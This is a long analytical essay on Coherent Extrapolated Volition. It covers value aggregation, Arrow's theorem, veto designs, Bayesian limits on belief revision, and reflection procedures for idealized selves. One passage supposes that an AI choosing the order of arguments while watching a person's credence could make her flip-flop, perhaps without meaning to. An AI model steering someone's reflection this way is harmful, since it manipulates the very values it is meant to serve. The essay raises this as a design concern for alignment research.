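*CEV*, a short online essay, argues that further extrapolation makes coherence harder to reach. It considers a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their ideologies are a poor guide to whether they are polite or arrogant from day to day, but a better guide to how they vote and which charities they support. If each could redesign the universe, ideology would determine almost everything, and one person's paradise would usually be hell for the others. Since extrapolation moves people from everyday choices toward ultimate ideals, the essay proposes first working out the coherent volition of humanity as it is, and only then extrapolating it.

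Commenters on the essay question both the objection and the proposal. One suggests that the AI should have people anticipate concrete situations they would live in, so that their grand ideals would count only as far as they applied there. Another points out that social pressure makes people's behavior converge faster than their values. If so, cohering first may find an agreement that depends on pressures a superintelligence could remove. Maya and Tomas return each other's borrowed tools even though they disagree about population ethics. Their shared neighborliness is real, but it doesn't settle how many people the galaxy should hold, so their disagreement would return once the AI extrapolated that far.

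Cohering first can also miss agreement that better information would reveal. Suppose Fred asks for box A and his sister asks for box B, but both want their mother to have the diamond, which is in box B. An AI that looked for agreement between their requests would find none and might drop the matter. If it corrected Fred's mistake first, they would agree on box B. Extrapolating first is therefore better when people disagree mainly about facts, while cohering first looks more attractive when they disagree about ideals. Which kind of disagreement is more common depends on how people's reflections actually go. Yudkowsky's small search lets the AI stop extrapolating once wishes cohere, though it must still check whether further extrapolation would produce objections.

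### Four outputs and the convergence each needs

A designer can also reduce the convergence a scheme needs by asking the reasoners for less.

| Output | What the AI learns | Convergence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full utility function | How good every outcome is compared with every other | Each person settles every tradeoff, repeated runs match, and people agree or accept a common way of weighing their differences |
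| Partial ranking | Which outcome is better in some pairs | Stable views and agreement on those pairs only |
| Probability distribution over moral views | How likely each view is to be right | Each person's credences settle and repeated runs match; different people need similar credences or a rule for pooling them |
| Short list of vetoes | What it must never do | Stable agreement on a few prohibitions, for whatever reasons |

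A full utility function for humanity may be unattainable even if every individual has settled preferences. Suppose three people rank three futures. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few fairness conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites impossibility results of this type against setting an AI's target by democratic representation.

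CEV partly avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the strength of people's wishes as well as their order. But the designer then has to compare how strong different people's wishes are, and the result can depend heavily on that comparison, as it does in the example of the sixty and the ten.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises further doubts about utility functions. It describes human values as a collection of evolved responses to different challenges. These values often conflict, and the paper argues that this is useful because an extreme solution that satisfies one value will usually violate another. If that is right, a procedure that removed all muddle could also remove a safeguard against extremes. However, the argument gives more reason to keep many values than to keep contradictions among them. A utility function with many components, each of which adds less as it is more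 fully satisfied, would also discourage extremes.

A partial ranking needs much less. Maya prefers a large happy population to a small one, Tomas prefers the small one, and both prefer either to paperclips. Their common ranking places both populations above paperclips and leaves the populations unordered. A partial ranking can also accommodate one person's inconsistent preferences. Arbital discusses someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits these preferences, but a helper can still make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. However, if the AI must choose between two options that the ranking leaves unordered, it needs some other rule.

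Calibrated reasoners naturally produce a probability distribution over moral views, which allows Maya to stay uncertain permanently. Her credence must still settle and come out much the same each time she reflects, since otherwise a single run's answer may be an accident of what she read first. Pooling different people's credences can also hide a dispute. If Maya's credence in a moral view is 0.95 and Tomas's is 0.05, their average is 0.5, which looks like shared uncertainty although each of them is nearly sure. Even a reliable distribution does not determine an action until the designer adds a decision rule.

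Vetoes need the least convergence, since people can support the same prohibition for different reasons and remain undecided about everything else. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan) recommends a related design based on constrained optimization, although it takes its prohibitions from outside standards instead of people's reflection. The AI pursues its objective within the constraints and refuses when no permitted action would work. It can always refuse, because refusal satisfies every constraint. But extrapolated people might ask for vetoes that refusal would violate. A veto on letting people starve, for example, rules out doing nothing, and it could clash with a veto on intervening without consent. The reasoners would then also have to agree on which veto comes first.

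They would also have to decide how many people it takes to impose one. Arbital says a strong minority should be able to prevent cruelty to animals when most people do not care much either way. It mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which representatives of different moral theories can spend limited influence on the decisions they care about most. But Yudkowsky added a note in 2023 accepting an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Bostrom's original version starts the bargaining from a baseline in which each participant has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1% of participants sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the others, the baseline is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. That is worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to give the malicious 1% all the resources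 in return for a promise not to create hell. A scheme that gives extra influence to people who care intensely has to limit what they can gain by threatening others.

### Whether to assume convergence at all

All four outputs require people's reflections to converge on something. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome…*, argue that alignment should not rest on expecting such convergence. They use "Axiom of Rational Convergence" to mean the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, will reach a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They think AI safety can likewise do without rational convergence.

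They also think the axiom is doubtful, because some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. They would ask how people can live together instead of which values to give an AI. Legislators, for example, can pass laws without coming to share one another's values, as long as they follow common procedures. The paper derives four design principles from this approach. AI systems should have rich information about their setting, communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, those systems should keep adapting to feedback, and many overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, should share control. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes a similar move in research on pluralistic alignment, where different stakeholders may set their own targets instead of combining their values into one.

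Leibo and colleagues present CEV as an example of the thinking they reject, but CEV does not need the axiom in full. It needs some overlap between people's extrapolated wishes, which is much less than a single ethics. Yudkowsky considered it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying moral theory exists, and he accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that careful versions of CEV treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. They still object that CEV lets an imagined agreement override people's actual views, and that objection applies even to a short list of vetoes.

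They also give a reason to doubt that people will easily agree on vetoes. Nearly everyone may support preventing human extinction as a slogan, but making it a usable goal raises questions about which costs are acceptable and which aspects of human life are essential to preserve, and many cultures rank sacred values above survival. A designer should therefore check whether people still agree on a veto after applying it to difficult cases.

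Persistent disagreement among ordinary people is only weak evidence that idealized people would disagree, because idealized people would have far more time and information than anyone has had. But there is no direct evidence that they would converge. A scheme that works even without convergence is safer than one that depends on it, which favors vetoes and partial rankings over a full utility function.

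Leibo and colleagues' alternative also needs some agreement, though mostly on procedures. They answer the charge of relativism by comparing society to a quilt whose patches may differ but whose stitching must hold. The stitching consists of courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, along with widely shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. People may go along with these arrangements out of self-interest, habit or fear of punishment, without endorsing their substance. A designer can find much more agreement of this kind than agreement on values, but relying on it assumes that no group or AI becomes powerful enough to ignore the procedures. CEV was meant for a superintelligence that might have that power. Local norms also cannot settle what happens in places that everyone shares. If Maya's community wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people and Tomas's wants to leave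 them empty, they will need a common procedure for deciding what happens to each galaxy.

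## Checking whether one reasoner settles when there is an answer to find

Suppose that Maya's question about happy lives has a correct answer, and that examining arguments gives her evidence about it. The standard model of rational learning is the ideal Bayesian, whose credences obey the rules of probability. When she learns something, her new credence in a claim is the credence she already gave that claim on the supposition that what she learned was true. She can stay open to revision forever and still expect to make only a limited number of large changes to her view.

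### Why large revisions run out

The limit comes from the rule that Maya's present credence must equal the average of the credences she might hold later. The same rule stops her from being 95% sure of a claim while expecting to change her mind. If her credence is 0.5, for example, she might think the next argument is equally likely to raise it to 0.75 or lower it to 0.25. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

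Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, used this property to connect how much a Bayesian changes her mind with how much she learns. They measure movement by squaring every change in credence and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so uncertainty is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. On average, movement equals the fall in uncertainty. The proof is short:

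1. Suppose the credence moves from p to q, where the possible values of q average p. The average of (q − p)² is then the average of q², minus p².
2. The average fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q). Because q averages p, this also comes to the average of q², minus p².
3. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty at every step, and so in total. Since uncertainty cannot fall below zero, total expected movement is at most p(1 − p), where p is the starting credence.

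If Maya starts at a credence of 0.5, she can expect the squares of her changes in credence to add up to at most 0.25 over her whole life of reflection. A change of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that sum, so she should expect at most 0.25/0.01 = 25 such changes. The limit cannot be any lower, because a credence that starts at 0.5 and is equally likely to go up or down by 0.1 at each step until it reaches 0 or 1 makes exactly 25 moves on average.

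An unlucky reasoner could make more than 25. But Augenblick and Rabin show, in the 2019 version of their paper, that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07 in squared movement, which is enough for 207 changes of 0.1. Their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. (They assume that she eventually learns the answer. If she never does, one can imagine somebody telling her at the end, which can only add movement.)

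A designer may care more about reversals than about individual moves, since an AI might get opposite instructions each time Maya's credence crosses from one side to the other. Suppose a ticket pays €1 if the claim is true, and its price always equals Maya's credence. A trader buys a ticket whenever the price is €0.40 or less and sells it the next time the price is €0.60 or more, so each completed climb earns at least €0.20. The trader may end up with one unsold ticket, on which they can lose at most the €0.40 they paid. But no strategy makes a profit on average if the price is a martingale. So 0.2 times the expected number of climbs, minus 0.4, cannot be more than zero, and the expected number of climbs is at most 0.4/0.2 = 2. The same reasoning about the opposite claim shows that Maya should also expect at most two falls from 0.6 or more to 0.4 or less.

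The limit on climbs from any credence a to a higher credence b is a/(b − a), which is much weaker when the gap is narrow. Between 0.49 and 0.51, the limit is 24.5. An AI that switches policy whenever Maya's credence passes 0.5 could therefore switch often, but one that switches one way at 0.6 and back at 0.4 should rarely have to.

These limits also explain why the credence converges. If it didn't, it would cross some gap, perhaps a tiny one, infinitely often. The expected number of climbs across any particular gap is finite, so the probability of infinitely many is zero. We only need to check gaps whose endpoints are fractions. These gaps can be put in a single endless list, so their zero probabilities add up to zero. The credence therefore converges with probability 1, as the mathematician Joseph Doob proved.

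*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) sets out a stronger theorem from Doob's 1953 work. When the full infinite series of observations would settle a hypothesis, a Bayesian's credence in it goes to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, again with probability 1.

### Testing a reasoner for excess movement

People revise more than an ideal Bayesian would. Augenblick and Rabin examined the predictions of more than 3,000 forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters whose credences moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a stable trait. On a large sports betting market, by contrast, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

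One possible cause of excess movement is base-rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to what one already believed. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model people with this habit and find that their beliefs can follow the latest signals and never converge. If Maya always gave too much weight to the last book she read, she could keep swinging even though her question had an answer.

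In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Most philosophical arguments are probably weak signals. If so, extrapolated people who kept this habit would change their minds too much from day to day, and too little when they met a decisive argument.

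A designer can test a simulated reasoner for excess movement without knowing any of the right answers, by recording its credences on many questions and comparing the total squared movement with the total fall in uncertainty. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. However, the test cannot detect errors in a move that starts from exactly 0.5, so a reasoner who always went from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass. A dogmatist who never moved would also pass, because she would show no movement and no fall in uncertainty. The designer should therefore also check that the reasoner responds to good objections.

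### Where the credence may settle, and when

A credence can converge without getting close to certainty. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) describes someone who hears the results of an endless series of coin tosses and has to work out whether the coin favors heads or tails by two to one, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but not the denomination, so someone who starts with a credence of one third in each denomination will keep it. Maya may likewise stay at 0.7 because no argument she could meet would distinguish the remaining possibilities. The AI then needs a rule for acting on an intermediate credence.

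The credence may also settle on a falsehood. Someone who starts out certain of a false claim will remain certain, since no evidence can move an ideal Bayesian from a credence of 1. Gong and colleagues call a case "deceptive" when a reasoner's credence converges to certainty in a false hypothesis, and they stress that she cannot tell this certainty from the justified kind. The theorems also don't protect a reasoner who misunderstands her evidence. *Divisible Updating*, a paper on alternatives to Bayesian learning, notes that Bayesian beliefs lead to the truth in correctly specified models. If Maya's model treats eloquence as a sign of truth, a long series of eloquent bad arguments could make her certain of something false, and her credence might rise smoothly on the way.

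The limits on movement also restrict changes in credence, not how many years those changes take. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe on one of the remaining days. Maya could face a similar situation if she thought her claim had a 50% chance of surviving 1,000 objections, each equally likely to be fatal, and was true only if it survived them all. Her credence would rise by less than 0.001 with each objection it survived. After 500 objections it would be about 0.71, and anyone who had watched the last fifty would think her view had settled. Yet there would still be a 29% chance that one of the remaining 500 would reduce her credence to zero.

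A long period without change is therefore poor evidence that a view has settled. A better test is how much more the reasoner expects her view to change. At a credence of 0.95, the remaining expected movement is at most 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, or fewer than five changes of 0.1. At 0.99 it is at most 0.0099, or less than one such change. A reasoner at 0.5 could still have all 25 changes to come.

When the stronger theorem applies, Maya's starting credences, if fully specified, determine a number of arguments after which she should be, say, 99% sure that her credence will stay within 0.05 of the truth. But that number could be so large that she would need a million years to get through the arguments.

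### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot argues that the convergence theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians because they force Bayesians to be certain that they will reach the truth, even on questions where failure is in a sense the normal outcome. He calls this "orgulity", an old word for pride.

His main example is a reasoner who sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to decide whether the whole sequence has some property, such as being all zeros from some point on. Maya faces this kind of question if she asks whether the successful objections to a moral principle will ever run out. No matter how many she has found, or how long she has gone without finding one, she can't be sure whether another will turn up.

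Belot calls a reasoner open-minded about such a question if no finite amount of data could settle her opinion for good. Whatever she has seen, some continuation would raise her credence to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. Many people would want a humble reasoner to be open-minded in this way, but it also makes her vulnerable. Someone could show her digits that raise her credence to one half or more, then digits that bring it back below, and so on forever. Belot calls the resulting sequence a flummoxer.

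Flummoxers are also typical in a mathematical sense. Suppose two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence, and one of them wants the reasoner to flip-flop forever. That player can succeed whatever the other does, by pushing the credence up and then down on every turn. Mathematicians call a set comeager, and regard it as large, when a player can guarantee in this way that the finished sequence belongs to it. The reasoner, however, gives the set of flummoxers a probability of zero.

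Belot objects that Bayesians are not allowed to admit any chance of failure. He does not blame them for failing on these sequences, since any other open-minded method would also fail on a comeager set. Someone might think a set of starting credences is the best available for a difficult problem and also think it could fail, but a Bayesian cannot coherently think both. Belot also rejects the reply that flummoxers are far-fetched skeptical fantasies, because in his setting observation eventually refutes every false hypothesis about the sequence. One of his examples is the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion, which might be chaotic and still look periodic for long stretches.

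Whether "large" in this sense should affect anyone's confidence is open to dispute. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1, yet the set of sequences in which this happens is small by Belot's standard. Nielsen and Stewart use this example in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* to show that giving a small set probability 1 can be reasonable. They think Belot needs only the weaker premise that modesty about one's eventual success should sometimes be permissible.

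In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando finds several natural classes of questions on which convergence to the truth is typical in Belot's sense too, but shows that every sufficiently complex class contains questions on which it is not typical. She emphasizes that the guarantee of convergence is always relative to the reasoner's own starting credences, and that nothing outside them ensures success.

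This last point matters more to a designer than the charge of pride. The limits of 25 moves and two climbs assume that Maya's probabilities for what she will meet next are right. If an AI chose her arguments while watching her credence, it could act as the flummoxing player, perhaps without meaning to, and she might reverse her view many more times than she expected. The designer should therefore fix the order of the arguments in advance or draw it at random, and Maya should know which method they used.

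### Two ways to allow more modesty

One step in the proof that a credence converges was to add up an endless list of zero probabilities and get zero. This step relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti thought the rule too strict. He imagined a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. All the tickets have the same probability, so the sum is infinite if that probability is positive and zero if it is zero. Countable additivity requires the sum to be one, because some ticket has to win, so it rules out such a lottery. Finite additivity, which applies the rule only to finite lists, allows it.

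The philosopher Adam Elga replied to Belot in 2016 that Bayesians who require only finite additivity can be modest, meaning that they can give a positive probability to never reaching the truth. Nielsen and Stewart defend this reply and show that such a reasoner can give a positive probability to every comeager set of failures.

An example with two coins shows the problem with this modesty. One coin lands mostly heads until a certain toss and mostly tails after that, while the other does the reverse. Maya does not know which coin she has, and de Finetti's lottery determines when it switches. Because each toss number has probability zero, she is always sure that the switch is still to come, however long she has been watching. Suppose she has the coin that ends up landing mostly heads. Once it has switched and she has seen enough heads, she will conclude that she has the other coin and that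 tails will eventually take over. She will become certain of the wrong answer, and she could have predicted this before the first toss.

Elga's own example has the same defect. As Gong and colleagues report it, the reasoner considers whether the long-run frequency of one outcome is 0.9, and she is sure from the start that she will end up certain of a falsehood. They deny that this is modesty, because once she is certain, she acts exactly as she would if she had ruled out deception from the beginning, so her earlier admission doesn't affect any decision.

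Dropping countable additivity can also remove the deadlines discussed above. Mathematicians call convergence with such deadlines almost-uniform convergence. If one excludes a set of cases, which can have as small a probability as one likes, each level of accuracy has a deadline that all the remaining cases meet. Under countable additivity, almost-uniform convergence follows whenever credences converge to the truth with probability 1. In 2021 Michael Nielsen published a theorem giving two conditions that were supposed to guarantee it for reasoners who are only finitely additive. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, proved that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Their counterexample satisfies both and converges to the truth with probability 1, but has no common deadlines. They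 also show that some reasoners who are only finitely additive do keep the deadlines, so a designer would have to check each case.

Brian Weatherson proposed imprecise credences in 2015 as another way to allow for modesty. An imprecise reasoner has a set of credence functions instead of one, and updates each of them in the usual way. Her functions might together assign a claim every probability from 0.4 to 0.8. Each function still assigns probability 1 to its own convergence to the truth, but it can assign a positive probability to another function's failure to converge. The reasoner therefore need not be certain that all her functions will reach the truth.

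A reasoner with imprecise credences may never learn anything. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, considers someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and includes every credence function compatible with her evidence. One of these functions might assign probabilities as if the coin had already landed tails a million times and heads once, so after 100 heads in a row it would still give the next head a probability of about 0.0001. However many heads she sees, the set contains another function that responds even less to the evidence, so the range of her credence never narrows.

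A designer could exclude the stubborn functions. If none could give its starting opinion more weight than ten imaginary tosses, then after 100 heads every function would give the next head a probability of at least 100/110, or about 0.91. Vallinder accepts that some subjective choice of this kind is needed, but points out that imprecise credences were supposed to avoid arbitrary choices. If a designer uses imprecise credences, the AI should keep the whole set of functions, because the lowest and highest values alone leave out part of what the person believes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*.

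The limits on revision are the safest result to rely on. For any fixed number of arguments, each with finitely many possible outcomes, their proof needs only finite sums, so they hold with or without countable additivity. They also hold for each function in an imprecise set, judged by that function's own probabilities. The theorem about reaching the truth is less useful to a designer because it describes what Maya must expect if she is coherent, and she would expect the same even if her starting credences were badly wrong.

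### When reflection brings new concepts

All these results assume that the reasoner can state every relevant possibility at the start. An ideal Bayesian would hardly need arguments, because the rules of probability require her to be certain of every logical truth already. To apply the model to Maya, a designer has to treat "this argument survived my scrutiny" as an observation whose probability Maya can estimate beforehand. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) develops a more realistic version of the theory for reasoners with limited computing power, but a reasoner may also lack concepts.

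Suppose Maya has considered only two views. She has credence 0.7 that adding a happy life always makes the world better, and 0.3 that it never does in itself. She then learns of a third view, on which adding a life is good only if the life is happy enough to pass a critical level. Philosophers of science call such a possibility an "unconceived alternative", and decision theorists use "growing awareness" for coming to recognize new possibilities.

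If Maya gives the critical-level view a credence of 0.4 and keeps the ratio between the old views, as one proposed rule requires, her credences in the old views drop from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.42 and 0.18. She had not averaged over the drop from 0.7 to 0.42, because she could not have described its cause, so her credence is no longer a martingale across this step. The limit on her future movement has also risen, from 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to 0.42 × 0.58, or about 0.24. Later arguments could bring her back to 0.7 and another new concept could lower her credence again, and this cycle could continue forever even though she responded sensibly at every step. New concepts can therefore keep a humble reasoner revising even when her question has an answer.

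Maya could prepare by reserving some credence for "none of the above". With a reserve of 0.2, her credences in her two original views start at 0.56 and 0.24. When she encounters the critical-level view, she can give it 0.15 from the reserve and leave the other two unchanged. The reserve also prevents overconfidence, because she can't give either view more than 0.8 while the reserve stays at 0.2.

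Updating the reserve on evidence is much harder. Suppose Maya is convinced by an argument that had a 50% chance of convincing her if extra happy lives are always good, and a 10% chance if they never are. To update, she also needs the probability that it would convince her if neither view is right, and she has no basis for a figure. If that probability is 0, her credence that extra happy lives are always good rises from 0.56 to 0.92. If it is 1, her credence stays at about 0.56. Anything in between is possible, so the reserve makes the effect of an ordinary argument very uncertain.

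Maya also has to guess how large the reserve should be. If the critical-level view deserves 0.4, a reserve of 0.2 is too small, and she has to take the rest from the older views. If she gives out three quarters of the reserve each time, it shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05 and then to 0.0125, which leaves almost nothing for a later discovery. To refill it, she has to lower her other credences again, which is another change her earlier averages did not include.

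Some new concepts also split an old claim in two. Maya may come to distinguish what is good for somebody from what makes the world better without being good for anybody in particular. Her credence of 0.7 was in a claim that did not separate these, and no reserve can determine how much of it belongs to each. "None of the above" also gives an AI nothing to aim at, though a large reserve is a reason to avoid actions it could not undo.

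Maya's credence can still converge if she never stops meeting new concepts, provided that the shifts they cause shrink quickly enough and she updates as a Bayesian in between. Shifts of at most 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, for example, add up to no more than 0.2. A designer should therefore record how much each new concept shifts her credence, and treat her view as settled only if the shifts are becoming small as well as rare. The AI should also search for missing concepts early and deliberately, since a reasoner who has met no new ideas for a long time may not have been shown any.

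## Checking whether reflection ends when values are partly chosen

The limits on revision apply when Maya's question has an answer and arguments give her evidence about it. But the question about happy lives may have no answer. Her reflection might then end only because she decides something, and she might decide differently if she reflected again.

### Why there may be nothing to find

Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, doubts that moral questions have definite answers, although people who are unsure about them usually assume they do. He compares these people to someone who sees a big gray animal behind some bushes and can't tell whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino, but knows it must be one of them. He thinks morality is more like the idea of "counting and things related to it" in the mind of someone who counts mammoths. That idea doesn't determine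 whether it includes fractions, imaginary numbers or geometry. Later mathematicians can extend it in several directions, none of which is what the mammoth counter really meant. Moral philosophers also lack the accepted methods that mathematicians have for deciding what counts as knowledge in their field, and even utilitarians disagree about what wellbeing is.

In a discussion below *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor gives a reason that applies specifically to Maya's question. He thinks ethics is about the interests of others. With a fixed group of people, this gives fairly good guidance, which is to help them get what they want and care about. But when a choice affects who will exist, people's interests don't determine how many people should exist, or which ones. One possible happy person would be grateful to have been born, while another, just as happy, would think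 it fine never to have existed. Maya could know everything about both and still have to decide whose attitude should guide her.

A moral realist can reply that a hard question may still have an answer. Gloor accepts that he could change his mind if sophisticated reasoners came to agree under ideal conditions. Nobody has observed such conditions, so a designer should prepare for both agreement and continued disagreement.

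### Environments and strategies

Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which is what the person has available, and a strategy, which is how they use it. His example of an environment is a comfortable place to think, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser that tries to be neutral about values. The outside world is paused while the person reflects. They can have simulated copies of themselves live other lives or experience new emotions. For example, one copy might first encounter effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, in San Francisco and another in Oxford. The copies write up what they learn, and the person can let one of them make the final decision.

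Reflection strategies range from conservative to open-minded. A conservative reasoner guards some opinions against change, which Gloor calls convictions. At the extreme, the reasoner's mind is made up and further reflection has no use. An open-minded reasoner tries to learn as much as possible without favoring any view or forming convictions yet. Most people would be somewhere in between. Maya might be convinced that she should help strangers but have an open mind about how many strangers there should be.

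A commenter on Gloor's essay thought it dangerous to shut out later arguments and asked how anyone could form a conviction without doing so. Gloor replied that a conviction is little more than great confidence that one won't change one's mind, plus extra concern about changing it for reasons one wouldn't endorse. A humble reasoner can have such convictions, but she has to judge which influences to guard against, and if her view is mistaken, she may guard against a good argument.

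### Why an open-minded strategy has to change before it ends

Gloor's procedure ends when the person gives the AI a specification of their values. Someone who still favors no view can't do this, so an open-minded strategy has to become more conservative as the end approaches. If there were a moral truth, the right time to form convictions would be when the person knew enough to see it. Gloor thinks that without one, no moment is uniquely right. More time and information would not change what it feels like to consider what to value, and many people might keep worrying that they were doing it wrong.

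This is a conjecture about how people would feel. Maya may not be able to get around it by reporting her credence once it stops changing, as it does for an ideal Bayesian under the convergence theorems. If there is no moral truth, her credence has to be about something else, such as what she would conclude after ideal reflection, and predicting that may not help her. Suppose she has to decide how much weight, from 0 to 1, to give to creating happy lives, and she adopts whatever weight she expects to end up with. Whether she expects 0.7 or 0.2, she will end up there and her prediction will be correct. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar loop, in which a fully informed person asks what is good, answers that it is whatever they would judge good if fully informed, and is left with the same question.

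Gloor gives two reasons why waiting is not always better than forming convictions early. First, anyone who sets up a reflection procedure already has to make judgment calls about it, and if they are qualified to make those, they may be qualified to form other convictions too. Second, people have much more experience with basic moral questions than with planning a series of virtual lives, so they may reasonably trust their moral judgment more than their ability to run the procedure.

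The first reason is weaker when a designer can avoid a judgment call by trying both options. Maya doesn't need a firm view on which book to read first if one copy of her can start with each. The strength of the second reason depends on the question. People have experience deciding whether to help a stranger in trouble, but not how many people should live in a galaxy. Gloor himself thinks open-mindedness is clearly right for someone who doesn't fully grasp the options, and that probably describes nearly everyone on the galaxy question.

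### Judgment calls that can change the result

Suppose Maya enters Gloor's mansion. If she spends years there alone, loneliness and boredom may affect her conclusions. If she invites her family, she may adopt some of their values out of sympathy, or say things to impress them. Gloor cites LessWrong writer Wei Dai's remark that present-day debate is closely tied to competition for resources and status. Without that competition, Maya might think more carefully, but she might also drift toward extreme values she could never motivate herself to live by.

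The pause in the outside world could also matter. Some people commit to a cause because they see a desperate need for it, and there is no such need inside the mansion. Gloor expects people there to see themselves more readily as guardians of a future utopia than as opponents of present injustice. If Maya reflects in these conditions, she may care more about creating happy lives than she would if she had just come from a famine.

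Maya also has to decide whether to increase her intelligence or give herself new emotions, and whether to trust the person she would become. She may not understand that person's reasons, and the altered Maya will probably approve of the change.

The order in which Maya hears arguments can affect which view she ends up with, even if she eventually hears all of them. Gloor suggests a model in which people become more attached to their principles each time they bring their beliefs into balance. Suppose the best argument for creating happy lives has a strength of 3 and the best argument against has a strength of 4. Maya adopts the first view she hears defended, with an attachment equal to the argument's strength, and the attachment grows by 2 once she has fitted the view into her other beliefs. If she hears the argument in favor first, her attachment reaches 5, and the argument against is too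 weak to change her mind. If she hears the argument against first, her attachment to that view reaches 6, and she keeps it. If she had compared the arguments before adopting either view, she would have chosen the view with the stronger argument. Even then, the adviser would have to put the arguments into words, and the wording could make one of them more appealing.

A designer could remove many of these choices by giving Maya less freedom. Gloor imagines an environment that consists only of yes-or-no questions written by a superintelligent adviser. Each set of answers leads to a type of values, as in a personality quiz. The adviser could make sure that no set of answers leads to fanaticism. But the adviser would then be making the choices that Maya makes in the mansion, and Gloor suspects that many people would refuse to let a quiz decide their values.

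Other choices, which Forethought calls "free parameters" of the idealizing procedure, remain no matter how good the environment is. They include how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple theories, how to resolve conflicting preferences, and how far the result may depart from the person's original views. Even if two copies of Maya became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, they could disagree about which experiences are best. That disagreement would affect almost everything a superintelligence built for them, though it might seem minor today.

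### Too many ideal selves

Carlsmith concludes that people cannot leave all these choices to an idealized version of themselves. He says, in a passage Gloor quotes, that hypothetical selves can't tell a person what to value unless the person lets them, so "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now".

He reaches this conclusion by considering ways to pick out the right ideal self. One is to give Maya all the facts. But if the facts she has now don't settle how she should weigh freedom against happiness, it is unclear why having all of them would. Another is to use the procedure she currently prefers, but she may have conflicting preferences about procedures or be mistaken about them. If she uses the procedure she would prefer after ideal reflection, she first has to know what ideal reflection is. It also isn't enough for a procedure to lead to a self who approves of it,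 because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her would call the change a corruption before reading it and an insight afterward. Her ideal self is an egoist if ideal reflection includes reading the novel, but may still be an altruist if it doesn't. She has to decide which of these selves has authority over her.

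The philosopher David Sobel raised a related objection in 1994, and crazy88 and a co-author apply it to CEV in an online essay. A person's outlook changes over time, so a fully informed version of Maya at 25 may give different advice from a fully informed version of her at 65. Following only one of them looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for tradeoffs. Sobel also considers a single adviser who lives every possible life in turn. The adviser would forget each life before starting the next, so that it doesn't affect how the next is experienced, and would recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel thinks this might drive the adviser mad.

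The essay's solution is a parliament of selves. The AI simulates versions of Maya that start at different times and develop along different paths, gives some of them seats, and lets them vote and trade. The essay argues that the result can be useful even if imperfect, because CEV needs a reasonably accurate estimate of what people value, not a definition of value.

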